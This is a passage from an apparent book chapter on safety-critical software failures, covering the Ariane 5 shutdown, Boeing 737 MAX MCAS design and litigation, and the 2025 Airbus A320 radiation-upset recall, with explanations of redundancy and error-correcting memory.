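Even then, the overflow need not have destroyed the rocket, since it happened in a calculation that was no longer needed. The fatal step was the response required by the specification, under which a unit that detected any exception had to report the failure, store the details and stop its processor. Lions says the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The rule suited random hardware failures, where a unit with a broken part should stop and let a working one take over, but not a design error that both units shared. The board thought the units should have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

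The processors therefore executed their instructions, and the specification required the shutdown. The unprotected conversion violated no requirement about Ariane 5's trajectory because none had been written. But the board blamed both "specification and design errors" and inadequate analysis and testing. It named no engineer and noted that partners at several contractual levels had jointly made the decision about the variables. In ESA's press release *Ariane 501* (1996), the agencies promised to follow all the board's recommendations. They would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the units from shutting down when they detected a fault, and test the electronics on real trajectories.

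### What reuse carries over

In a 2020 column in *Communications of the ACM*, Leveson writes that the guidance software was "perfectly safe" in Ariane 4. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system that the software controls, so code that is safe in one system may be unsafe when reused in another. She compares this to firing a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but safe only in the desert.

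In 1993, Leveson and Turner suggested that rewriting software from scratch may often be safer than reusing it. A rewrite for Ariane 5 might well have dropped the alignment function after lift-off, but reluctance to change working software is also reasonable. An FDA study cited in the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found that faulty software accounted for 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, and that in 192 of those the defect was introduced during software maintenance.

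The Ariane board wanted suppliers of critical equipment to declare any limits on its use that resulted from how they had built it, which would take less work than a rewrite. For the guidance unit, the declaration could have been one sentence warning that both units would stop if BH passed 32,767 while the alignment function was running.

### Correct until shown to be at fault, or the reverse

The board traced the shutdown rule to a general view in the Ariane programme that software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault. Anyone who holds that view will take an exception as a sign of broken hardware. The board suspected that the same view had shaped other parts of Ariane 5's software. It favoured the opposite view, that software should be assumed faulty until accepted best-practice methods show that it is correct.

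A committee of the US National Academies, which wrote the 2007 study for the National Research Council, put this more bluntly: software is "guilty until proven innocent". The developer has to convince the regulator that the software is dependable, and the regulator does not have to find the flaw. (Some courts have presumed the reverse, that a computer works unless someone shows otherwise.)

The committee was stricter than the Ariane board in that it did not accept the use of a particular development method as grounds for calling software dependable. It thought the data on such methods were too poor. It asked developers to state what the system would achieve in the physical world and what they were assuming about its surroundings, and to support that claim with both tests and analysis. This would have made a difference to Ariane 5. An engineer could have shown that the guidance software met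 a specification that omitted the trajectory, but would have had to look up the trajectory to show that the unit would report the rocket's attitude throughout an Ariane 5 flight.

Assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct is expensive. The committee conceded that developers could not meet its standard at reasonable cost without radical changes, including much simpler designs. Suspicion is also not enough by itself, since Ariane's developers checked every conversion and still misjudged BH.

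### How often the specification is at fault

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving control systems in HSE's *Out of control* (2003). A trade article, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, gives the primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
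| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification faults were the largest category by a wide margin, but they accounted for only 15 of the 34 incidents, or 44 per cent. HSE has not changed the analysis since the first edition in 1995, and the sample is selective because HSE used the cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. The figures also cover control systems as a whole, so some of the faults may not have involved software.

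O'Reilly's *What Went Wrong?*, a book about accidents in process plants, quotes HSE's finding and gives an example that involves no software. A plant used its ordinary water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm so that staff would know to bring in another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but the alarm measured pressure.

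*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines safety-related errors that testers found in the software of two NASA spacecraft, 87 in Voyager's and 122 in Galileo's. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake lay behind it, and what flaw in the development process had made that mistake likely. In about half of the errors (52 per cent for Voyager and 47 per cent for Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. The main cause of these errors was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements, rather than bad coding. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of them.

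The same error can therefore count as a coding error or a requirements error, depending on how far back the investigator traces it. Lutz's sample probably also leans towards requirements errors, because it contains only errors that survived until integration and system testing, and earlier checks would have removed many simple slips. None of these errors caused an accident, since testers caught them before the software went into service.

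In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, NASA's Lorraine Prokop sorted 55 incidents of failure in service from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. She attributed 40 per cent to missing code, which includes missing requirements, and 18 per cent, or ten incidents, to traditional programming mistakes. She placed Ariane 5 among those ten rather than under missing code, although a few more instructions to protect BH would have prevented the shutdown. Prokop acknowledges that these judgements are subjective, and her disagreement with the Ariane board supports this. She also remarks that in all 55 incidents one could argue the software "performed exactly as programmed", so that description does not distinguish one kind of failure from another.

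The National Academies committee went further than any of these figures, writing that "only a tiny proportion of failures can be attributed to bugs", by which it meant code that fails to meet its specification. It made an exception for security, where the overwhelming majority of reported vulnerabilities are in the implementation. But the committee said that complete and reliable data on software failures were hard to find, so "tiny" is better read as the opinion of experienced engineers than as a measurement. The studies give good reason to think that specifications cause more safety trouble than coding does, but they do not establish how much more.

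### What "complete" does to Leveson's thesis

Leveson says in the *Communications of the ACM* column that, of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years, "none have involved erroneous implementation of correct, complete, and safe requirements."

That can be true even though Leveson and Turner called the Therac-25 "fairly unique" in 1993 for having coding errors involved. The Tyler bug was a coding error, but AECL apparently had no complete set of requirements for the code to violate. Leveson explains in the 2020 column that whenever people blame an accident on the program's logic, she finds a lack of adequate requirements behind it.

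The word "complete" does not quite make Leveson's thesis true by definition, because a counterexample is easy to imagine. In one version of the flooded stairwell, the programmer broke a sensible written requirement about when to stop the pump. If the rest of the specification had been complete, that flood would have refuted the thesis.

In practice, requirements are never complete. Lutz and Mikulski write in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that people working on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment. Prokop gives the example of the F-22 fighter, whose computers crashed in 2007 when it crossed the international date line on its first deployment. She asks whether somebody should have written a requirement for calculations to allow for the crossing, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the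 error. She thinks requirements in practice are not nearly detailed enough to prevent many such failures.

If no real system has complete requirements, Leveson's statement holds only because there are no cases to test it on, and no accident can count against it, whatever the programmer did. It would be equally true that no accident has ever involved a broken wire in a system with complete requirements.

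Leveson's claim becomes testable if a specification counts as "complete" when it covers the danger in question. The test is then whether the code broke a written requirement that would have prevented the accident. Ariane 5 supports Leveson, since no written requirement covered the new trajectory. The Mars Climate Orbiter seems to count against her, because its software violated the project's documentation. She could reply that the specification should also have required a check on the incoming figures, but someone could make the same kind of reply after any coding error.

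In a paper on spacecraft accidents, Leveson noted that several official reports implicated the software but never investigated how it was developed. Without that information, investigators cannot tell whether the programmer misread a good requirement or never received one.

The thesis holds up better as advice on where engineers should put their effort. Verification is good at catching code that departs from a written requirement, because testers can compare the two. The errors that reach service will therefore tend to be ones that nobody wrote a requirement against. A mathematical proof that Ariane's guidance software matched its specification would have confirmed that both units would shut down.

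### Who owns a requirement that nobody wrote

The engineers who built the guidance unit were in a position to know its 16-bit limit, and the people planning the flight knew the trajectory. Neither fact was alarming by itself. Lutz found the same problem on Voyager and Galileo, where safety-related interface errors came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them. She advised projects to divide responsibility among teams but keep the teams communicating.

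The best candidate for owner is therefore whoever has the authority to combine the parts, because they can demand information from everyone else. Leveson likewise assigns the writing of requirements to systems engineers, who deal with the whole machine, and not to software engineers alone. The Ariane 5 board asked for "clear cut authority and responsibility" among the partners, which suggests that it found both lacking. The supplier should still have told the others its unit's limits, even though the specification did not require it.

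A case from Afghanistan shows why the person using the equipment is usually the wrong one to hold responsible. According to the National Research Council, an American soldier entered the coordinates for an air strike into a satellite navigation receiver, saw a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The receiver was designed to reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change. Three soldiers reportedly died. That reset is reasonable in a device used only for navigation, but lethal in one used to direct air strikes. The council thought that a hazard analysis should have revealed the danger. It would then have been easy to require the software to check that the target was a safe distance away before sending the coordinates.

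Someone who owns a requirement can miss it without being at fault. Prokop judged that 16 per cent of the incidents she studied depended on something the project could not reasonably have known in advance, such as unfamiliar aerodynamics or highly unusual sensor readings. The owner in such a case still owes an explanation. The Ariane partners have less of an excuse, because they knew that the new rocket would fly a new trajectory and agreed to leave it out of the requirements.

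## Boeing 737 MAX: software that relied on the pilots to correct it

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor led software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Unlike the Ariane 5 engineers, who had thought their overflow could not happen, Boeing's engineers had discussed false sensor readings, repeated activation and slow pilot reactions years before the crashes, and had decided that pilots would cope.

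Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its harsher judgements are one party's, but it quotes Boeing's emails and test records at length.

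### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new airliner. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, whose existing engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. To make them fit, engineers mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift, or stalls. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but the rules called for a smooth change. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

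When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing had already put a system of the same name on a military tanker, the KC-46. The tanker's version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had limited power. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the control column.

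The 737 MAX also has two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but its MCAS read only one at a time. If the pilots raised the nose and the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose again. To stop this for good, the pilots had to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser with a pair of switches.

MCAS was first designed to work only at high speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Two activations without correction from the pilot could then move the stabiliser by 5 degrees. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became "too heavy" to move after two uncorrected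 activations.

### The two flights

The Lion Air aircraft had the same trouble on the flight before the one that crashed. A mechanic in Denpasar had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one. Malaysiakini reported that the Indonesian investigators concluded that a Florida repair firm, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated the sensor, and that they found strong indications that the airline's staff had not tested it when they installed it. The mechanic supplied photographs of the work, but they showed a different aircraft.

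On the flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told them to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several cockpit warnings in the maintenance log but mentioned neither the stabiliser's movements nor the switches.

The next day a new crew took off from Jakarta without that information. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, while the crew dealt with several other warnings. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

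The aircraft operating Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, had no known faults when it took off. Its left sensor soon began sending false readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

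The lost vane was a random hardware failure, and the miscalibrated sensor resulted from somebody's poor work. MCAS responded to both the same way because each produced a false reading of a high angle of attack.

### Requirements that could not all hold

The House committee's account of MCAS contains no coding error. The software received a high reading and moved the stabiliser as its design required. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. In an unfinished draft, it found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances".

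Some Boeing engineers misunderstood the design. In June 2016 one of them asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". It did not shut down on either flight that crashed. A program cannot detect a plausible but false reading unless it has something to compare it with, and MCAS did not compare the two sensors. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both.

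Boeing's written requirements for MCAS also included two general ones, that it have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and that it not "interfere with dive recovery". MCAS violated both on each flight. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told Congress that MCAS had caused a dive when the crews did not counteract it as Boeing had assumed they would.

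So the code matched the detailed requirements but violated the general ones, and no programmer could have satisfied both. A program that trusts one sensor, and can move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees every time that sensor reports a high angle, will interfere with recovery from a dive whenever the sensor is wrong. The water tank's owner also had conflicting requirements, wanting both a very high stopping level and a dry stairwell. Aviation's software standards mainly address whether code matches its requirements, so they offered little protection.

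Although MCAS broke a written requirement that would have prevented both crashes, it is consistent with Leveson's thesis that no software accident has come from badly implementing good requirements. The programmers correctly implemented detailed requirements that were themselves unsafe.

The MAX did have a bug, in an alert called AOA Disagree, which was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors gave different readings. The FAA had certified the alert as a standard feature, but the software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, had tied it to an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing blamed the supplier, but it had tested the software itself in July 2015 and missed the fault. It reported the problem to the supplier in August 2017, then went on delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or pilots. The alert had no control over MCAS and would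 only have given the crew a clue to what was wrong.

### Four seconds

Boeing relied mainly on the crew to counter a false activation. It assumed that the event would look like *runaway stabiliser trim*, a fault pilots already knew, in which the electric motor drives the stabiliser towards one end of its range. In line with FAA guidance, it also assumed that pilots would follow the usual procedure within four seconds.

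That assumption affected how much hardware the system needed. Under the FAA's general approach to failure analysis, no single broken component should be able to cause a catastrophe, meaning multiple deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft. A designer can argue for one sensor if pilots always respond to a false activation in time, but not if some respond too late, because the failure is then catastrophic. Boeing's hazard assessment rated a false activation as less than catastrophic, so it did not require a second sensor.

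Boeing had evidence against this rating from the start. In November 2012 an engineer described simulator trials with two test pilots. One, with help from a colleague, dealt with the runaway in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing did not raise it, and between 2015 and 2018 it issued six internal documents that repeated both results and called four seconds "typical". If the trials involved only those two pilots, only one of them had responded that quickly.

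The trials were also easier than the real event. According to the NTSB, Boeing never tested how pilots would respond to a false activation combined with all the other warnings a failed sensor sets off. On the Lion Air flight, the bad reading also made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and produced false speeds and altitudes. Ordinary runaway trim does not cause these effects. The FAA's figure also had little evidence for it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, could find no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times.

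In June 2016, a test pilot noticed that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabiliser. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought MCAS and over time ended up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is what happened in both crashes. At a meeting two days later, staff agreed that other systems would also react to a false reading and that MCAS did not need to be redesigned to handle one. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. That is true only if the pilot fully reverses each movement before the next begins, because otherwise the movements add up.

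### Leaving MCAS out of the manual

Boeing wanted pilots to be able to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 some employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name only inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser. Boeing has since pointed out that it repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and customers and called it new. The House committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the system but objects to how the company described it.

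On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA asking permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the earlier version better. The FAA official who approved his request did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

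Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, rather than details of its systems. The earlier Lion Air flight gives this some support, because the third pilot chose the right switches although Boeing had told very few pilots that MCAS existed. But the Indonesian investigators thought that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of Speed Trim. Boeing was in effect using pilots as an interlock to stop MCAS if necessary, but it had removed the description of MCAS from their manual.

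### What the FAA and Boeing's managers knew

The FAA does much of its certification through *authorised representatives*, Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated approval of it to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

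Boeing maintains that it told the FAA many times about the wider operating range of MCAS, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. JATR agreed that the agency was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but found that separate groups had received the information in fragments. Some certification documents never described the extension to low speeds. FAA staff wrote 88 papers on particular certification issues with the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. JATR thought a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

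Delegation can work well because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider, but in this case their knowledge did not reach the FAA. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". At least four representatives later prepared, reviewed or received documents containing the ten-second result. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

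Even Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it read only one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a ten-second delay in the pilots' response could be catastrophic. He told the committee's staff that he was responsible for the requirements and the design, but that the engineers reported to other managers: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." Teal had authority over nearly all the parts, so he was largely responsible for demanding the missing sensor check. His ignorance is a weak excuse, because he could have asked what happened when the sensor failed. But Boeing had also organised the work so that its chief engineer could approve a system without learning the answer.

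### Pilot error and design error

The official investigators disagreed about how much the crews contributed. According to AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019), the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, covering the design of MCAS, the crew's performance and training, and the airline's maintenance. The Ethiopian investigators named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading as the single probable cause, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, which quotes the finding in full.

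The NTSB objected that the causes should have included the crew's handling of the emergency. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, took a similar view. The summary line of its *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists "inappropriate crew actions" (translated from the French) between the damaged sensor and the activation of MCAS. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some of those involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played a greater role than the design.

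The case against the pilots is stronger for the second crash than for the first. The Lion Air crew had no manual that mentioned MCAS and no record of how the previous crew had survived. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, four months after Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every airline with a 737 MAX. Its first officer had only 207 hours on 737s, and its captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator.

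Inexperience does not explain everything, though. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, and the two Lion Air pilots had more than 5,100 and 4,200. The NTSB, which wanted Ethiopian investigators to say more about the crew, had examined the pilots' responses on both fatal flights and on the earlier Lion Air flight, whose crew landed safely but needed a third pilot's help. It found that the three crews reacted differently and that none reacted as Boeing had assumed.

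Each account can be right about what caused the crashes, since better flying might have saved the aircraft and a second sensor would have. But the pilots' mistakes do not excuse Boeing in the way a driver's mistake might excuse a carmaker, because Boeing had made a prompt response part of its argument that one sensor was enough. It therefore needed good evidence that ordinary crews would respond promptly. If they could not, their failure is also evidence that the hazard rating was wrong. The airline and its crew may still deserve some blame for what they did with the information they had by 2019. Boeing deserves more, because it had the ten-second result and years to act on it.

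### A charge of misleading the regulator

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading it about MCAS. The charge was not for designing MCAS badly. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge if Boeing paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws for three years. Prosecutors also charged Forkner with fraud, but a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

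Two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal and that in May 2025 the department returned with a new agreement under which Boeing would not be prosecuted, arguing that a jury might acquit the company.

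Boeing agreed to pay a fine of $243.6 million, add $444.5 million to a fund for the victims' families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Divided equally, the $444.5 million comes to about $1.3 million for each person killed. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He said the law did not let him refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

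Thirty-one families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against them. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called an earlier challenge "premature" in 2023 and now ruled that the families were too late. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the agreement.

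The families had earlier won a ruling that the people on board were victims of Boeing's crime. Cassell argued that an honest account of MCAS would have led to pilot training, which would have prevented both crashes. The pilots' response is central to this argument, as it is to the "pilot error" account, but Cassell held Boeing responsible for it.

For some relatives, the money was not the main issue. Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive* reported that Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in Ethiopia, said he did not think there could be "meaningful accountability without a trial". A criminal trial could have publicly examined who at Boeing knew what. The settlements in the Therac-25 cases likewise ended the questioning of AECL's staff.

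### Damages

Boeing has settled nearly all the civil claims, mostly on confidential terms. Rosenblatt's *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of Boeing 737 Max crash victim* describes a 2021 agreement between Boeing and most of the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Boeing admitted sole responsibility for the crash and agreed not to ask for the cases to be moved to the families' home countries, where awards might be smaller. The families gave up any claim to punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim.

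The juries therefore had only to decide how much Boeing should pay. They awarded $28.45 million to the husband of Shikha Garg in November 2025, $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo in May 2026, and $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan in August 2026. Știrile ProTV's *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime* reported that two suits over the Ethiopian crash remained and that the last Lion Air case had ended in February. The Stumo family, one of two that did not sign the 2021 agreement, plans to appeal for the right to seek punitive damages from Boeing executives and parts manufacturers.

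"Sole responsibility" here means that Boeing must pay compensation. It does not contradict the American and French investigators' finding that the crew contributed to the crash, or identify anyone inside Boeing who was at fault.

The FAA is investigating a separate software fault in some 737 MAX aircraft. In rare circumstances, the fault could disengage an automated flight guidance system during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* (September 2026).

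## The Airbus A320 recall of 2025: when the machine departs from its program

In the accidents described so far, the processors executed their instructions correctly, even when the code was wrong or a sensor supplied false data. In October 2025, a flight-control computer on an Airbus A320 may have departed from its program because radiation flipped one of its bits. Nobody died, but Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft to change the software.

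### Flight 1230 and the recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather. Its nose dropped without a command from the pilots, and the autopilot corrected it in four to five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of American accident records, lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants among the 124 people on board. The crew diverted to Tampa, Florida.

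The A320 is *fly-by-wire*, meaning the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Two identical elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) control the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue told the FAA that flight recorder data pointed to the second ELAC, and that the airline replaced it. The BEA thinks the nose probably dropped while control was passing from one ELAC to the other.

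On 28 November, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told airlines to replace software version L104 on one model of the computer, the ELAC B, with the previous version, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight. Airbus warned that in the worst case the elevators could move by themselves far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the change compulsory the same day.

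The recall covered about half of the 11,300 A320-family aircraft that The National (2025) reported to be in operation. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated the labour at three hours, or $255, per aircraft. Most aircraft needed only a software upload, but Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware. Within days, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

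Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of pilots losing control in flight, AeroMorning reports, so airlines gave up that benefit when they removed it. The recall applied to all the newer A320neo models with L104, but to older models only if they had certain wing features, such as upturned wingtips. The danger therefore seems to have depended on the airframe as well as the computer.

### What investigators know and what they suspect

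The flight data showed that the aircraft pitched down and that the second ELAC was at fault, but nobody has shown that radiation caused the fault. Airbus reached that explanation by elimination, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre. Airbus engineers tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a bit changed by radiation. This method is sensible because a changed bit leaves no damage for an investigator to find, but it works only if the engineers considered the true cause.

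Official statements are more cautious than the news coverage was. In its preliminary report of January 2026, the NTSB made no finding of its own about the cause, but noted that Airbus had identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, also cites Airbus's assessment and uses the same phrase about a malfunction of the computer. It still bars L104 from the recalled aircraft but now allows versions later than L103+. The NTSB has not announced a cause, and NTSB Reports lists its investigation as ongoing. Investigators watched Thales, the French company that makes the ELAC, examine both computers. They also sent other components to their manufacturers, so the investigation covered more than the ELAC.

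Even if radiation was the cause, it may not have come from the Sun. Airbus blamed solar flares, but SIDC points out that there was no burst of solar particles on 30 October. It considers a cosmic ray, a high-energy particle from outside the solar system, more likely. According to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, said after the recall that it was still unknown whether a particle had disrupted the JetBlue plane's computer.

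### How a particle flips a bit

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical state representing 0 or 1. A fast particle passing through the chip can leave enough charge to change a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. Engineers call this a *single-event upset*. It does no lasting damage, so the memory cell can store the next bit correctly.

It is less certain which particles do this at cruising altitude. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls that chip makers stopped an early wave of upsets by removing slightly radioactive thorium from their silicon. Researchers at Boeing blamed neutrons for the upsets that remained. Ladkin traces their claim to a single experiment whose main result did not seem to fit it, though he warns that he is writing from memory.

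An upset is very unlikely to affect a particular number on a particular aircraft, but much more likely to affect that number somewhere in a large fleet. During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, SIDC reports, radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level, and upsets in aircraft memory may have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte. If upsets rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate is about 6. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so a particular 32-bit number would suffer an upset about once in 42 million hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would fly that many hours in less than two years. If each aircraft carried a hundred such numbers, the fleet would have an upset in one of them about once a week. The ELAC's chips may be more or less sensitive than this, but a designer cannot dismiss the danger just because a single aircraft will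 probably never experience such an upset.

### Voting, spare copies and error-correcting memory

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that airliners do without radiation-resistant chips because these are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power. Airliners rely mainly on redundancy. In one common arrangement, three computers do the same calculation and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give, so if a particle upsets one computer, the other two outvote it.

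A program can also keep redundant copies of its own data. Daniels helped write the software for the landing gear of the Airbus A380 in the early 2000s, and EASA required the developers to protect it against upsets even though the system already had redundant channels. They identified the critical data and kept three copies of each item.

The controller for the water tank, whose stopping level of 250 centimetres became 506 when one bit flipped, shows how this works. Suppose it had stored the level three times, and a particle had hit the second copy:

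| | Stored bits | Value in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 011111010 | 250 |
| Second copy | **1**11111010 | 506 |
| Third copy | 011111010 | 250 |
| Majority | 011111010 | 250 |

The program takes the vote one column at a time. In the first column the copies hold 0, 1 and 0, so the result is 0. The three copies match in every other column, so the full result is 250. The program then uses that value and writes it over the damaged copy.

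The vote can go wrong only if particles damage at least two copies before the program repairs the first. If each copy has a probability *p* of damage between checks, independently of the others, the chance of this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about three in a million. The true risk is lower, because a column-by-column vote gives a wrong result only if the same bit has flipped in at least two copies.

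On the A380, one of the three copies was the *complement* of the other two, with every 0 written as 1 and every 1 as 0. A fault that filled all three with zeros would therefore show up as a disagreement. Voting does not help, however, if the program stores the wrong number in all three copies.

*Error-correcting memory* uses less space than three full copies. The simplest version adds one parity bit to a group of bits, chosen so that the number of ones is even. The group 1011 has three ones, so its parity bit is 1. If any single bit then flips, the count becomes odd, so the memory can detect the error but not locate it. A Hamming code can locate it by using overlapping groups. It can protect four data bits with three parity bits, each covering a different selection of bits. Each of the three checks can pass or fail, which gives 2³ = 8 possible outcomes. One means that nothing is wrong, and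 each of the other seven identifies which of the seven bits to flip back. If two bits flip at once, the checks identify the wrong bit.

Airliners typically have this kind of memory, but Daniels notes that it does not protect numbers in the processor's registers and cache. Software has to guard against upsets there, for example by repeating a calculation or checking whether a result is plausible. Official guidance from 2011 also advises programmers to avoid tests for exact equality. The faulty line in the tank controller was such a test, because it stopped the pump only at exactly 250 centimetres.

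### How an update can open a gap

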